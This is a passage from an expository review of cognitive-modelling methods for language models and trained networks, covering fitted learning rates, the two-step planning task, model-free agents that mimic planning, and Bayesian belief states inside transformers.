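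Both studies also asked for an immediate answer, whereas many newer models first reason in writing. This could matter a lot, because in earlier work by Hayes and colleagues, telling language models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the relative-value bias. In a fit to the choices alone, this would appear as a change in ω, even if the model had switched to a different procedure. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), which studies the effect of written reasoning, warns that human-like choices may not be enough to show that language models use the same hidden computations as people.

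### The same player with different learning rates

If a learning rate is a property of the player, it should stay roughly the same across tasks. Eckstein, Master and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), in which 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. The average rates differed so much between tasks that they fell in largely separate ranges. Claude's rates for its own plays also changed between the first and third experiments of Schubert and colleagues.

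| Player | Task | Rate after good surprises | Rate after bad surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Learn which key goes with each picture | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| People | Learn which flower each butterfly prefers | 0.22 | fixed at 0 |
| People | Find the gold when the correct box keeps switching | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude | Four casinos, own plays only | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Claude | One casino at a time, with another player | 0.36 | 0.08 |

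Some of the variation among people makes sense at the computational level, since recent outcomes should count for more when the correct box keeps switching. Some of it comes from the fitted models. The model for the picture task had a separate working-memory component, which could account for fast learning and leave only slow learning to the delta rule. Eckstein and colleagues found that people's learning rates in one task did not generalize to the others, although measures of decision noise did to some extent. They concluded that a parameter with the same name can measure different things in different tasks. A rate of 0.86 therefore describes Claude in one game under one model, and we shouldn't expect the same number in another game.

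### Memory and habit

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, revisited the picture task using seven datasets from 594 people. Each picture had one correct key and two wrong ones, so Collins could test whether people who made a mistake tended to choose the wrong key they had tried less often. A delta-rule learner should do this, because each failure lowers the value of the key it tried.

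With only a few pictures to learn, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, they had almost stopped doing so in four of the five datasets that went that high. Models that combined working memory with a delta rule could not reproduce this, even when the delta rule ignored bad outcomes. The best model combined working memory, which learns at once but soon forgets, with a habit that strengthens whatever key the person pressed:

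H ← H + α(1 − H)

This habit follows the delta rule, with every outcome counted as a win, and performs at chance on its own. But when Collins simulated memory and habit together on two slot machines, memory led the player to choose the better machine often enough for that choice to become habitual. The habit's choices then looked much like those of a reinforcement learner.

Collins warns that repetition can appear in a fit as unequal learning rates, and working memory as a high learning rate. The fit to Claude had both unequal rates and a high rate. Claude could see every past payout in its prompt, as well as its own past picks, which it could repeat. Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Hayes and colleagues fitted a model with separate memory and habit components.

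Other recent work also casts doubt on the delta rule as an account of people. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a computer-generated program that models human choices among four options. The program seemed to correct the chosen option's value by a prediction error, but the researchers could simplify this step to overwriting the old value with the latest reward. This is equivalent to the delta rule with α = 1, where V + (r − V) = r, so no prediction error is needed. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) found that successful models of a large human dataset needed flexible memories of past events, not just running reward predictions. So even if a language model and a person have the same fitted learning rate, perhaps neither runs the delta rule.

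## Simulated agents: model-free strategies that look like planning in the two-step task

Researchers have also used language models' choices to study whether a model plans or merely repeats choices that were rewarded. They usually use the two-step task, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to separate model-based planning from model-free learning in people. Other researchers have since run simulated agents through the task. Because they wrote the agents' programs, they could check whether the standard analysis identifies the right algorithm. In some versions of the task, the analysis labels an agent that never plans as a planner.

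### One rewarded rare transition

Later studies often present the task as a story about space travel. The player picks ship A or ship B. Ship A flies to the red planet 70 percent of the time and to the blue planet 30 percent of the time, and ship B does the reverse. Each planet has two aliens. The player picks one to trade with and receives either treasure or nothing. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the player has to keep learning.

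Suppose the player takes ship A, lands on the blue planet by a rare transition, and gets treasure. A model-free learner credits ship A, so it becomes more likely to take that ship again. A planner credits the blue planet, so it becomes more likely to take ship B, which usually goes there.

To keep the arithmetic short, give each planet a single alien and reuse the numbers from the slot-machine example (every value starts at 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 5). The model-free learner then takes ship A again with probability 0.68, like the slot-machine player after its win. The planner raises the value of the blue planet to 0.65, leaves the red planet at 0.5, and works out what each ship is worth:

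A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.545

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.605

It therefore takes ship A again with probability 0.43. The same calculation for the other three outcomes gives these probabilities of taking the same ship again, known as stay probabilities:

| Last round | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Rare transition, treasure | 0.68 | 0.43 |
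| Common transition, nothing | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Rare transition, nothing | 0.32 | 0.57 |

A model-free learner responds only to the reward, whereas the effect of a reward on a planner reverses after a rare transition. Researchers take this interaction between reward and transition as the sign of planning.

Both agents use the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3, but one applies it to ships and the other to planets. We therefore can't tell from a fitted learning rate which agent made the choices.

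People's choices show both patterns. They repeat rewarded choices more often overall, but the effect of a reward also depends on the transition. The usual conclusion is that people mix the two strategies, and researchers fit a hybrid model in which the value of each ship is

Q = wQ_planner + (1 − w)Q_model-free

The weight w runs from 0 for pure model-free learning to 1 for pure planning.

### How much planning earns

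Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds of agent for ten sessions of 10,000 rounds each. With parameters tuned to maximize reward, the model-free agent got a reward in 55.8% of rounds and the planner in 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that picked ships at random and learned only which alien to trade with.

If the aliens' chances of giving a reward are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the best aliens on the two planets differ by only about 0.13 on average. A player that always picked the ship that usually goes to the better planet would reach that planet 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a player that picked ships at random. It would therefore earn only 0.2 × 0.13, or less than 0.03, more rewards per round than the random player.

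Akam and colleagues were concerned that animals would give up on a demanding strategy that brought so little reward, so they studied a reduced version of the task in which planning brings more. Common transitions happen 80 percent of the time, and each planet offers only one action. One planet gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and they swap odds every 50 rounds. In this version, the model-free agent got a reward in 59.4 percent of rounds and the planner in 64.9 percent, close to the 68 percent that a player would get if it always knew the better planet.

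Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that planning does not increase reward in the original task across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness. They traced this to five features of the task. The aliens' odds are too similar and drift too slowly, and ships sometimes go to the wrong planet. Having a choice of aliens makes the choice of ship matter less, and a single win or loss gives little information about an alien's odds. Changing any one of these features hardly strengthened the relationship between planning and reward, but changing all five strengthened it about 230-fold.

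In the new version, each round starts with one of two pairs of ships. Within each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple planet. The single alien on each planet gives between −4 and 5 points. After a good reward on the red planet, a planner will choose the ship that goes there, whichever pair it sees, while a plain model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

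People who played the new version had a median w of 0.48, compared with 0.27 for those who played the original. Earnings were also more strongly correlated with w in the new version (0.55) than in the original (0.10), so people seem to plan more when planning increases their earnings.

However, w has this meaning only if the hybrid model is right. In the original task, BIC favored a purely model-free model, while AIC, which usually penalizes extra parameters less, favored the hybrid. Kool and colleagues kept the hybrid for consistency with earlier work and because they could not have studied w without it.

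### Why a plain model-free agent can look like a planner

In the reduced task, the plain model-free agent of Akam and colleagues also showed the planning pattern. It was less likely to repeat a rewarded choice after a rare transition than after a common one, even though its program ignores transitions.

The cause is what the agent had learned before the round began. Suppose the red planet currently pays 80 percent of the time and the blue planet 20 percent, so ship A is the correct choice. An agent that takes ship A lands on the blue planet and gets treasure in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of rounds, while one that takes ship B lands on the red planet and gets treasure in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent. If the agent takes both ships equally often, four out of five rewarded rare transitions therefore follow the wrong choice. By the same reasoning, four out of five rewarded common transitions follow the correct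 choice.

A learning agent tends to choose wrongly when it has little preference between the ships. The reward still raises the value of the chosen ship as usual, but that ship started with a smaller lead over the other, or none, so the agent is less likely to choose it again than after a correct choice. The rare transition doesn't affect what the agent learns, and only indicates that the agent was more likely to have had a weak preference before choosing.

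This effect is much weaker in the original task, where the planets are more alike. If the best aliens on the two planets give rewards 60 and 50 percent of the time, only about 55 percent of rewarded rare transitions follow the wrong choice. Akam and colleagues detected the effect in their 100,000 simulated rounds, but thought it was too small to cast doubt on earlier studies of people.

Akam and colleagues tested a correction that an earlier study had suggested. The standard analysis is a logistic regression that uses the reward, the transition and their interaction to predict whether the player will repeat the last choice. The correction adds a variable for whether that choice was correct, meaning that the chosen ship usually goes to the planet that currently gives more reward. This variable accounts for the effect of the agent's earlier preference. With it included, the interaction effect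 vanished for the model-free agent and shrank by about a third for the planner.

When the odds drifted instead of switching between two levels, a yes-or-no variable did not completely remove the false pattern, so Akam and colleagues had to use the actual difference between the planets' odds. The new variable is correlated with the interaction it is meant to correct, so researchers may need more data to get reliable estimates.

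### Learning what a reward predicts

The correction does not help with model-free agents that use more information than the experimenter expected. Akam and colleagues built one that they called the reward-as-cue agent. It treats the last round's planet and outcome as a cue, much as an animal might treat a light or a tone, and learns a separate value for each ship after each of the four possible cues. In the reduced task, it learns to take

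- ship A after treasure on the red planet or nothing on the blue planet
- ship B after treasure on the blue planet or nothing on the red planet.

When ship A makes a rare flight to the blue planet and finds treasure, this agent switches to ship B, as a planner would. It switches only because it has learned that ship B tends to lead to treasure after a trip that found treasure on the blue planet, and it never works out where ship B goes. Once it has learned this, it doesn't need to update any values when the planets swap their odds of treasure. Its strategy is a habit, but it produces a strong planning pattern even after the correction for correct choices.

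Akam and colleagues distinguished the reward-as-cue agent from a planner with a lagged regression, which predicts each choice from the events of several earlier rounds. A planner's estimates combine many rounds, so the influence of each round fades gradually. Only the most recent round influenced the reward-as-cue agent's choices.

Their latent-state agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden states, one where treasure is more likely on the red planet and one where it is more likely on the blue planet, and it updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with both states equally likely and finds treasure on the blue planet. Treasure there has a probability of 0.8 if blue is the better planet and 0.2 if it is not, so the agent puts the probability that blue is better at 0.8. It then lowers this to about 0.79 to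 allow for the 1-in-50 chance that the planets have just swapped. If it next finds nothing on the red planet, the probability rises to about 0.94.

The agent usually takes ship B when it believes blue is better and ship A when it believes red is better. These links are fixed, so the agent never has to predict where a ship will go. Yet it earned about as much as the planner and showed the same interaction after the correction. The influence of earlier rounds on its choices also faded gradually, so the lagged regression didn't distinguish it from the planner either.

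Akam and colleagues agree that this agent's hidden states, which represent which planet is better, are a kind of world model, and they see model-free and model-based learning as the ends of a spectrum. But they reserve the term "model-based" for agents that predict which state an action will lead to. If we told both agents that the ships had swapped routes, the planner could use this at once, while the latent-state agent would keep taking the wrong ship. Experimenters can therefore try to tell the two agents apart by reversing the transitions during the task.

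Kool and colleagues' new task doesn't completely rule out such strategies. Its payouts drift unpredictably, so a player can't learn to anticipate alternating blocks, as it might in the reduced task. But a player could still learn a fixed response to each combination of last payout and current pair of ships. Those responses could take it back to a planet that just gave a high payout even when the pair of ships changes, as planning does.

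### Why comparing likelihoods worked

Akam and colleagues could still identify every agent by fitting all the models to its choices. In both versions of the task, the model that had generated the choices always had the highest likelihood.

This was possible because the agents, unlike the delta rule and recency-weighted rereading, are not observationally equivalent. The planner keeps a separate value for each planet, so finding nothing on the red planet does not change its estimate of the blue one. The latent-state agent treats the same result as evidence that the blue planet is better. Both agents become more likely to take ship B, but by different amounts. The differences were small, especially in the original task, but 100,000 rounds were enough to detect them.

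The comparison also depended on including the true model among the candidates. The planner model fitted the latent-state agent's choices better than either of the plain model-free models. If Akam and colleagues had compared only those three, they would have identified the latent-state agent as a planner, and more data would only have made them more confident in that mistake.

Strategies are harder to identify in real experiments because people typically play only about 200 rounds, their strategies won't match any candidate exactly, and they may combine several. Akam and colleagues nevertheless doubt that most people in the original task use latent-state strategies, because experimenters tell them how the ships work and they have little opportunity in so few rounds to discover which rewards predict which choices. Such strategies are more plausible in animals, which train for much longer.

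### Planners that look model-free

A planner can also look model-free, so a general tendency to repeat rewarded choices does not prove model-free learning. One of Akam and colleagues' planners kept revising its estimates of where the ships go. When it revised them very quickly, it needed only one rare flight by ship A to the blue planet to predict that ship A would go there again. If it found treasure on that flight, it took ship A again, as a model-free learner would.

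*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) examines another such case, which Dezfouli and Balleine had raised. A player might plan over whole sequences, such as "take ship A, then pick the left alien", and carry them out without paying attention to the planet on the way. If a sequence ends in treasure, the player learns that it leads to treasure and repeats it, even after a rare transition, so this form of planning produces the model-free pattern.

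Morris and Cushman noticed that this works only because every win looks the same. They replaced the wins and losses with payouts from −5 to 5, which encourages players to track where each payout came from. With these payouts, simulated planners that used sequences no longer produced the model-free pattern. People still did, and they also showed signs of planning over sequences. These results are better evidence for model-free learning in people than the original task could provide, because the two explanations no longer predict the same behavior.

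### The claim that GPT-3 plans

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the two-step task to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They ran 200 games of 20 rounds each, with the earlier rounds listed in the prompt. After a rare transition, GPT-3 was less likely to take the same ship again than after a common one if it had found treasure, and more likely if it had found junk. Binz and Schulz wrote that these findings suggested "a deliberate model-based approach".

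The findings count against a plain model-free learner. Binz and Schulz used the original odds, under which the false planning pattern is tiny, and GPT-3's difference after treasure was large enough to be clear in fewer than 4,000 pairs of consecutive rounds. But both tests use only the previous round, so a reward-as-cue player or a latent-state player would also pass them.

People would need a lot of practice to learn a reward-as-cue strategy. A language model might not need any, because this version of the task names each ship after its usual destination, so the player chooses between a spaceship to planet X and a spaceship to planet Y. If the record ends with an arrival at planet X followed by treasure, the player can take the ship whose name contains "planet X". For a transformer, this requires little more than finding the latest outcome and copying the name of the planet next to it.

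This strategy works without estimating the value of either planet or comparing the ships' likely destinations, though some people might still call it planning because the name indicates where the ship should go. Neutral names would make the strategy harder to use. In the human version of the task that *Centaur* (2024) includes in its training data, the ships have names like S and C, and players have to learn where they go.

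Binz and Schulz noticed that their two-step result conflicts with their other results. GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to deliberate. In a test of causal reasoning, it made the same predictions for two causal structures that called for different ones. They also warn that GPT-3's choices might change with the prompt, and that its success may partly reflect how easy these classic tasks are. A lagged regression on the existing games could test for the reward-as-cue strategy. To test for a latent-state strategy, researchers would need to fit it alongside a planner, probably with many more rounds.

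### A score for planning

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) turned the planning pattern into a score in *CogBench*, a set of psychology experiments for language models. They ran the same task on 35 models and regressed each model's stay probabilities on the reward, the transition and their interaction. The score is the interaction coefficient, which they call "model-basedness". GPT-4 scored well above the average person, and larger models tended to score higher.

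The same imitators can get a high score. In the example at the start of this section, a reward changed the planner's stay probability by about +0.15 after a common transition and −0.15 after a rare one, an interaction of 0.30. A reward-as-cue player doesn't plan, but if it always followed its rule, it would stay with probability 1 or 0, giving an interaction of 2, almost seven times the planner's.

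Among real planners, the score also depends on how random their choices are. A planner with a higher β follows the same procedure but shows a stronger interaction. Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so GPT-4 may have scored above people partly because it chose more consistently. People's scores also fall when they mix in model-free learning or repeat choices out of habit. GPT-4's score therefore doesn't measure how much it plans.

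Coda-Forno and colleagues also observe that the proprietary models that could solve the task had planning scores at least as high as people's, and suggest that performance can indicate model-based planning. But planners and model-free learners earn the same on average in this version of the task, as the paper's appendix says. A model that collects a lot of treasure has chosen good aliens or been lucky, and neither requires planning which ship to choose.

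When five of the language models had to reason in writing before answering, instructions to think step by step raised the planning score by 65 percent on average, and instructions to step back and identify the relevant principles raised it by 119 percent. The score would rise if written reasoning led the models to consider where the ships go, but it would also rise if the reasoning helped them apply a simple rule, such as following the last treasure, more consistently.

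### A network trained without a model

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from step to step in its internal activity. They used a model-free method to train it on many related tasks so that it could learn a new one from its input history alone, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. They then froze the weights, so any further learning had to happen in the network's activity.

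In Wang and colleagues' version of the two-step task, common transitions occurred 75 percent of the time. In each ten-round game, one destination gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the network had to find out which was which. The network's stay probabilities showed what they describe as a perfectly model-based profile. On the standard interpretation, a model-free training method had produced a network that plans.

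Wang and colleagues are more cautious. They cite Akam and colleagues and suspect that their own network uses a model-free strategy with a suitable representation of the situation. The task's design makes this plausible. The transition probabilities were the same in every game, so training could store fixed links between destinations and actions in the weights. Each game also had exactly two possible hidden states, as the latent-state agent assumes.

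Even a reward-as-cue strategy would do well here, because a single outcome at either destination identifies the better one with 90 percent probability, and remembering earlier rounds adds little. The large difference in payouts can also make a plain model-free learner look like it is planning. But that learner should still show a general effect of reward, so the perfectly model-based profile is evidence against it. The stay probabilities cannot distinguish a planner from the other two strategies.

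The experiment shows that a network can learn a procedure that doesn't resemble the method used to train it. Language models are also rewarded for good answers during training, and we can't infer from the training method alone whether they plan within a prompt.

Wang and colleagues also fitted the delta rule to a similar network playing slot machines. The fitted learning rate was higher in games where the odds changed quickly than in those where they changed slowly. When they fitted the same models to a simulated delta-rule player with a fixed rate, they recovered that rate in both kinds of game. These results are good evidence that the network adapts how strongly it relies on recent payouts. But the fit improved when they allowed for some choices unrelated to the estimated values, which they took as a sign that the network was not running exactly the delta rule.

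### Tests on newer models

For recent models, the closest test to the two-step task may be one by Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), who had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 choose between two options whose odds changed during the game. All three almost always repeated a rewarded choice, but they switched relatively rarely after an unrewarded one. A simple reward-as-cue player would switch after every unrewarded choice, so it describes these models poorly in this game. But the game has only one step, so it can't show whether they would plan in the two-step task.

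*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests how well small fine-tuned language models predict people's choices in the two-step task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the task to challenge claims about Centaur.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two standard baselines for the task, a model-free learner and the hybrid with weight w. Neither includes a latent-state strategy. If some participants used one, the hybrid could fit them better than the model-free baseline and give them a high w, even though they never worked out where a ship would go.

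## Networks trained toward a known optimal solution

For some tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, researchers can calculate the best possible behavior exactly. If a network learns to perform such a task almost optimally, we know which function it computes, and we can ask how much this reveals about the steps it takes.

### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian predictions

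*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training on many related tasks pushes a network toward Bayes-optimal behavior. In a simple case, the training program picks a coin's bias θ at random from a known prior, tosses the coin several times and has the network predict each toss without being given θ. The penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty and starts again with a new coin.

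Averaged over all the coins, the penalty for a sequence is

L = −Σ P(x) ln π(x)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of tosses x, P(x) is how often a sequence comes up across all the coins, and π(x) is the probability the network gives it. This average is smallest when π equals P. The network then predicts the next toss with probability

π(next | history) = Σ P(θ | history) P(next | θ)

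where the sum runs over the possible biases. This is the Bayesian prediction, which weights each bias by its probability given the tosses so far.

Suppose every coin bias is equally likely and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. Coins that favor heads are more likely to start this way, so 60 percent of the training sequences with this start continue with heads, which matches the Bayesian estimate (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). A network that predicts 0.60 has an average penalty of 0.673 on the next toss, compared with 0.683 for one that predicts the observed frequency of heads, 0.67. Training therefore favors 0.60, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

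The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal solution and that training finds it. It also covers only the kind of sequence that occurred in training, so a network trained on sequences of ten tosses may make errors on sequences of a hundred.

The penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so networks with the same outputs get the same penalty whether they count the tosses, correct a running estimate or reread the whole sequence. Ortega and colleagues point out that a coin predictor needs only the two counts, so heads-tails and tails-heads could leave it in the same state. Training doesn't enforce this, and networks that start from different random weights can end up with different systems of internal states. However, in one small recurrent network the researchers trained, the states did form a grid much like a table of the two counts.

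### A two-rate fit to networks trained for reward

Schubert and colleagues used this kind of training to test whether Claude's unequal learning rates might be rational. They trained small transformers to collect reward in the casino tasks, with each machine's chance of paying drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After the weights were frozen, the networks collected more reward than Claude or people did. The two-rate delta rule again fitted the choices better than the one-rate rule, with a posterior probability of 0.99, and the learning rate was again higher for good surprises.

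The learning rate of the optimal estimates in this task falls with every play of a machine and is always the same for wins and losses, so these estimates do not follow a rule with two constant rates. If the networks were close to optimal, we need to explain why such a rule fitted them so well. Part of the explanation is that the 0.99 comes from comparing the two-rate rule only with the one-rate rule, which also has a constant rate.

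The declining rate itself could produce the asymmetry, making a player that treats wins and losses alike look as if it learned mainly from wins. Suppose a Bayesian player has won six of its eight plays on the left machine and has never tried the right one. Its estimates are 7/10 for left and 1/2 for right. Two losses in a row lower left to 7/12, or 0.58, still above right. A delta rule with a single rate of 1/3, the correct rate for a first play, would lower left to 0.47 after just one loss, predicting a switch. But with a separate rate of 0.08 for losses, left falls only to 0.59 after both losses, almost exactly the Bayesian value. The rate for wins can stay high because raising left's value too far still predicts the same choice.

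This example shows only that the explanation is possible. Researchers could test it by simulating an exact Bayesian player in the casinos and fitting the two-rate rule to its choices, or by adding a declining-rate model to the candidate set, but Schubert and colleagues did neither.

Exploration is another possible reason. An optimal player also considers what it could learn from trying a machine, and the fitted rules have no term for this. The training made exploration less valuable by discounting each later reward to 80 percent of the one before. With four casinos in random order, a reward on the next visit to the same casino counted on average half as much as an immediate one. A short-sighted player would tend to stay with a machine that paid fairly well, and a low learning rate for losses could also fit that behavior. Schubert and colleagues did not vary the discount, but their second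 experiment partly tests this explanation, because it showed the payouts of both machines and left nothing to gain from exploring. The fit still gave more weight to outcomes that supported the network's choice, so exploration can't be the whole explanation. The difference in weight was even larger than for Claude.

The networks may also have fallen short of the optimum, for example by repeating their own earlier picks, which they received as input. The fitted models had no term for repetition, so the study did not test this explanation. Schubert and colleagues also did not measure how close the networks came to optimal play. They relied instead on the theory of Ortega and colleagues and on experiments in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which used recurrent networks and much shorter games.

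In the third experiment, the program made some of the choices, and a single learning rate was enough for those choices. The program picked both machines equally often, so a better-than-expected outcome supported the machine the network currently favored only about half the time. If the unequal rates reflect a tendency to stick with a favored machine, the difference between them should roughly cancel out here. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks processed the outcomes of their own choices differently.

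Schubert and colleagues conclude that it is rational to update beliefs asymmetrically in these tasks. The networks' success is evidence that choices like theirs earn a lot of reward. But the exact Bayesian estimates are symmetric, so the choices could be rational without any asymmetric updating.

### Mapping one system's states onto another's

Mikulik and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internal workings of recurrent networks they trained on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks with known optimal solutions. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. Several strategies can be equally good in the slot-machine tasks, so the researchers compared rewards instead of choices, and again found almost no difference.

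They then compared internal states using the simulation relation from theoretical computer science. Each system is a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ that assigns a state of M to every state of N and meets two conditions. First, matched states must always give the same output. Second, the machines must stay matched after every input x:

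φ(next state of N after x) = next state of M after x, starting from φ(current state of N)

Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. A coin predictor that stores the number of heads and tails simulates one that stores the full list of tosses, because every list has only one pair of counts. The reverse isn't true, because a count of one head and one tail would have to correspond to both heads-tails and tails-heads.

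Since a network's states are continuous, Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to approximate φ and measured one error for the states and another for the outputs. The optimal player simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks didn't always simulate the optimal player accurately. The researchers suspect that the trained networks retained distinctions the task didn't require, such as the order of the tosses.

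For coin tossing, successfully mapping the network's states to the counts adds little to the behavioral result. A network that always predicts optimally must be in different states after histories with different counts, because some later series of tosses would require different predictions. A map from states to counts must therefore exist, however the network computes its predictions. A map from counts to states would be more informative because it would show that the network discards the order of the tosses, but this mapping sometimes failed.

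Untrained networks often had about as low a state error as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network ends up in a different state after almost every history. Its activity then preserves the whole history, and a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from it. A low state error therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the counts. The output error separates trained from untrained networks better, but it depends largely on how they behave.

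Even perfect simulation in both directions could not distinguish counting from error correction. A player can recover the counts from a stored estimate and the number of plays, or the estimate from stored counts. Simulation treats each update as a single step, so it can't show whether the player added 1 to a count or multiplied a prediction error by a declining rate.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without memory, which received a list of recent observations instead of carrying a state forward as the recurrent networks did. When the list covered the whole game, the networks without memory performed almost as well as the recurrent ones on some tasks, though not on others.

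### Predicting a transformer's outputs without its weights

The optimal solution also depends on the prior, and a network trained on a limited set of tasks could adopt either of two priors. Suppose a network is trained on only two coins, which land heads 20 and 80 percent of the time. A memorizing predictor considers only those two coins. After three heads and a tail, it assigns probability 16/17 to the second coin and predicts heads with probability 0.76. A generalizing predictor, which starts by treating every bias as equally likely, predicts heads with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

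Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*) trained transformers on three families of tasks: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. They varied how many different tasks each network saw and how long it trained. The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they often generalized at first and memorized later.

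Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's output as a mix of the two predictors, with weight w on memorizing. In the coin example, w = 0.5 would give 0.72. The weight depends on training:

ln[w/(1 − w)] = γN^(1−a)ΔL − (ln 2)(K_M^b − K_G^b)

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimate each complexity by compressing the code and data that predictor needs. Early in training, the generalizing predictor has the advantage because it is simpler, but as N grows, the memorizing predictor's better fit can outweigh its complexity.

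The researchers fitted only γ, a and b for each setting, using a subset of the training conditions, and then predicted the outputs in those conditions and others. On average across many variants of the networks and tasks, the model explained 97 percent of the variance in regression and agreed with the networks on 92 percent of classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The model also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

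This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to one set of choices, because a few parameters predict how behavior changes across training conditions. Wurgaft and colleagues believe this predictive power supports the faithfulness of their model. It supports the model as a description of what the networks compute and why training favors that computation, but Wurgaft and colleagues distinguish such accounts from mechanistic ones, which explain how a network implements a strategy.

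The behavioral model's success doesn't show that a network contains two predictors and mixes their answers. The coin network could reach 0.72 by averaging 0.76 and 0.67, or by a single calculation from the counts that gives a number in between. The behavioral model makes the same predictions either way, since it uses no information about the network's weights. If the two predictors are separate parts, researchers should be able to disable one and leave the other working.

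### Belief states inside transformers

More recent studies look for the Bayesian quantities themselves. They often use hidden Markov models, in which hidden states change at random and influence the visible outcomes. An optimal predictor needs a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. In Akam and colleagues' latent-state agent, the belief state was its estimate of which planet was better.

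In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief state gives a probability for each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple decoder, to read the beliefs from the network's activity, and recovered the fractal. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

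In a second process, different belief states often give the same next-token prediction but different predictions further ahead. Distances between belief states in the network's activity closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not those between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information needed only for predicting later tokens.

Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly, although a linear probe can't recover the same geometry from it. Optimal behavior therefore doesn't guarantee this form of representation, so finding it in a trained network is a discovery about that network.

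In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how small transformers arrive at such beliefs. Exact Bayesian updating computes each new belief from the previous one. The transformers instead used attention to add up separate contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In one network, each contribution shrank by a factor of about 0.55 per token of distance, like the weights of past payouts under a delta rule with α = 0.45. The next part of the layer then transformed this sum into nearly the correct belief.

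The researchers tested this account by changing the process so that contributions had to alternate between positive and negative. A single attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) can't produce this alternation, because attention weights are never negative. As expected, a one-head network performed worse and had an incomplete belief geometry, and adding a second head fixed both problems. These results are good evidence that these networks reach Bayesian beliefs by rereading the sequence, but the sum matched the networks' activity closely for only part of the range of processes tested, and the networks were very small.

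Other small transformers may use attention differently. The attention weights in Piotrowski and colleagues' networks depended mainly on distance, but *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) describes networks whose weights closely match the posterior probabilities. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found that small transformers could match exact posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit. They also found that transformers and two recurrent architectures differed in which basic operations of Bayesian inference they could perform. Networks with optimal outputs may therefore use different internal operations to produce them.

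Researchers have also found belief states in language models not trained on such processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then leveled off. One model's predictions typically became about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues note that a model could reach this accuracy with a shortcut based on recent tokens, without computing a belief state.

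Linear probes trained on the models' activity recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Targeted changes to the part of the activity that the probes had identified kept the models' predictions about as accurate as before, while inserting an unrelated belief there made them much worse. This is evidence that the models use the belief information as well as contain it.

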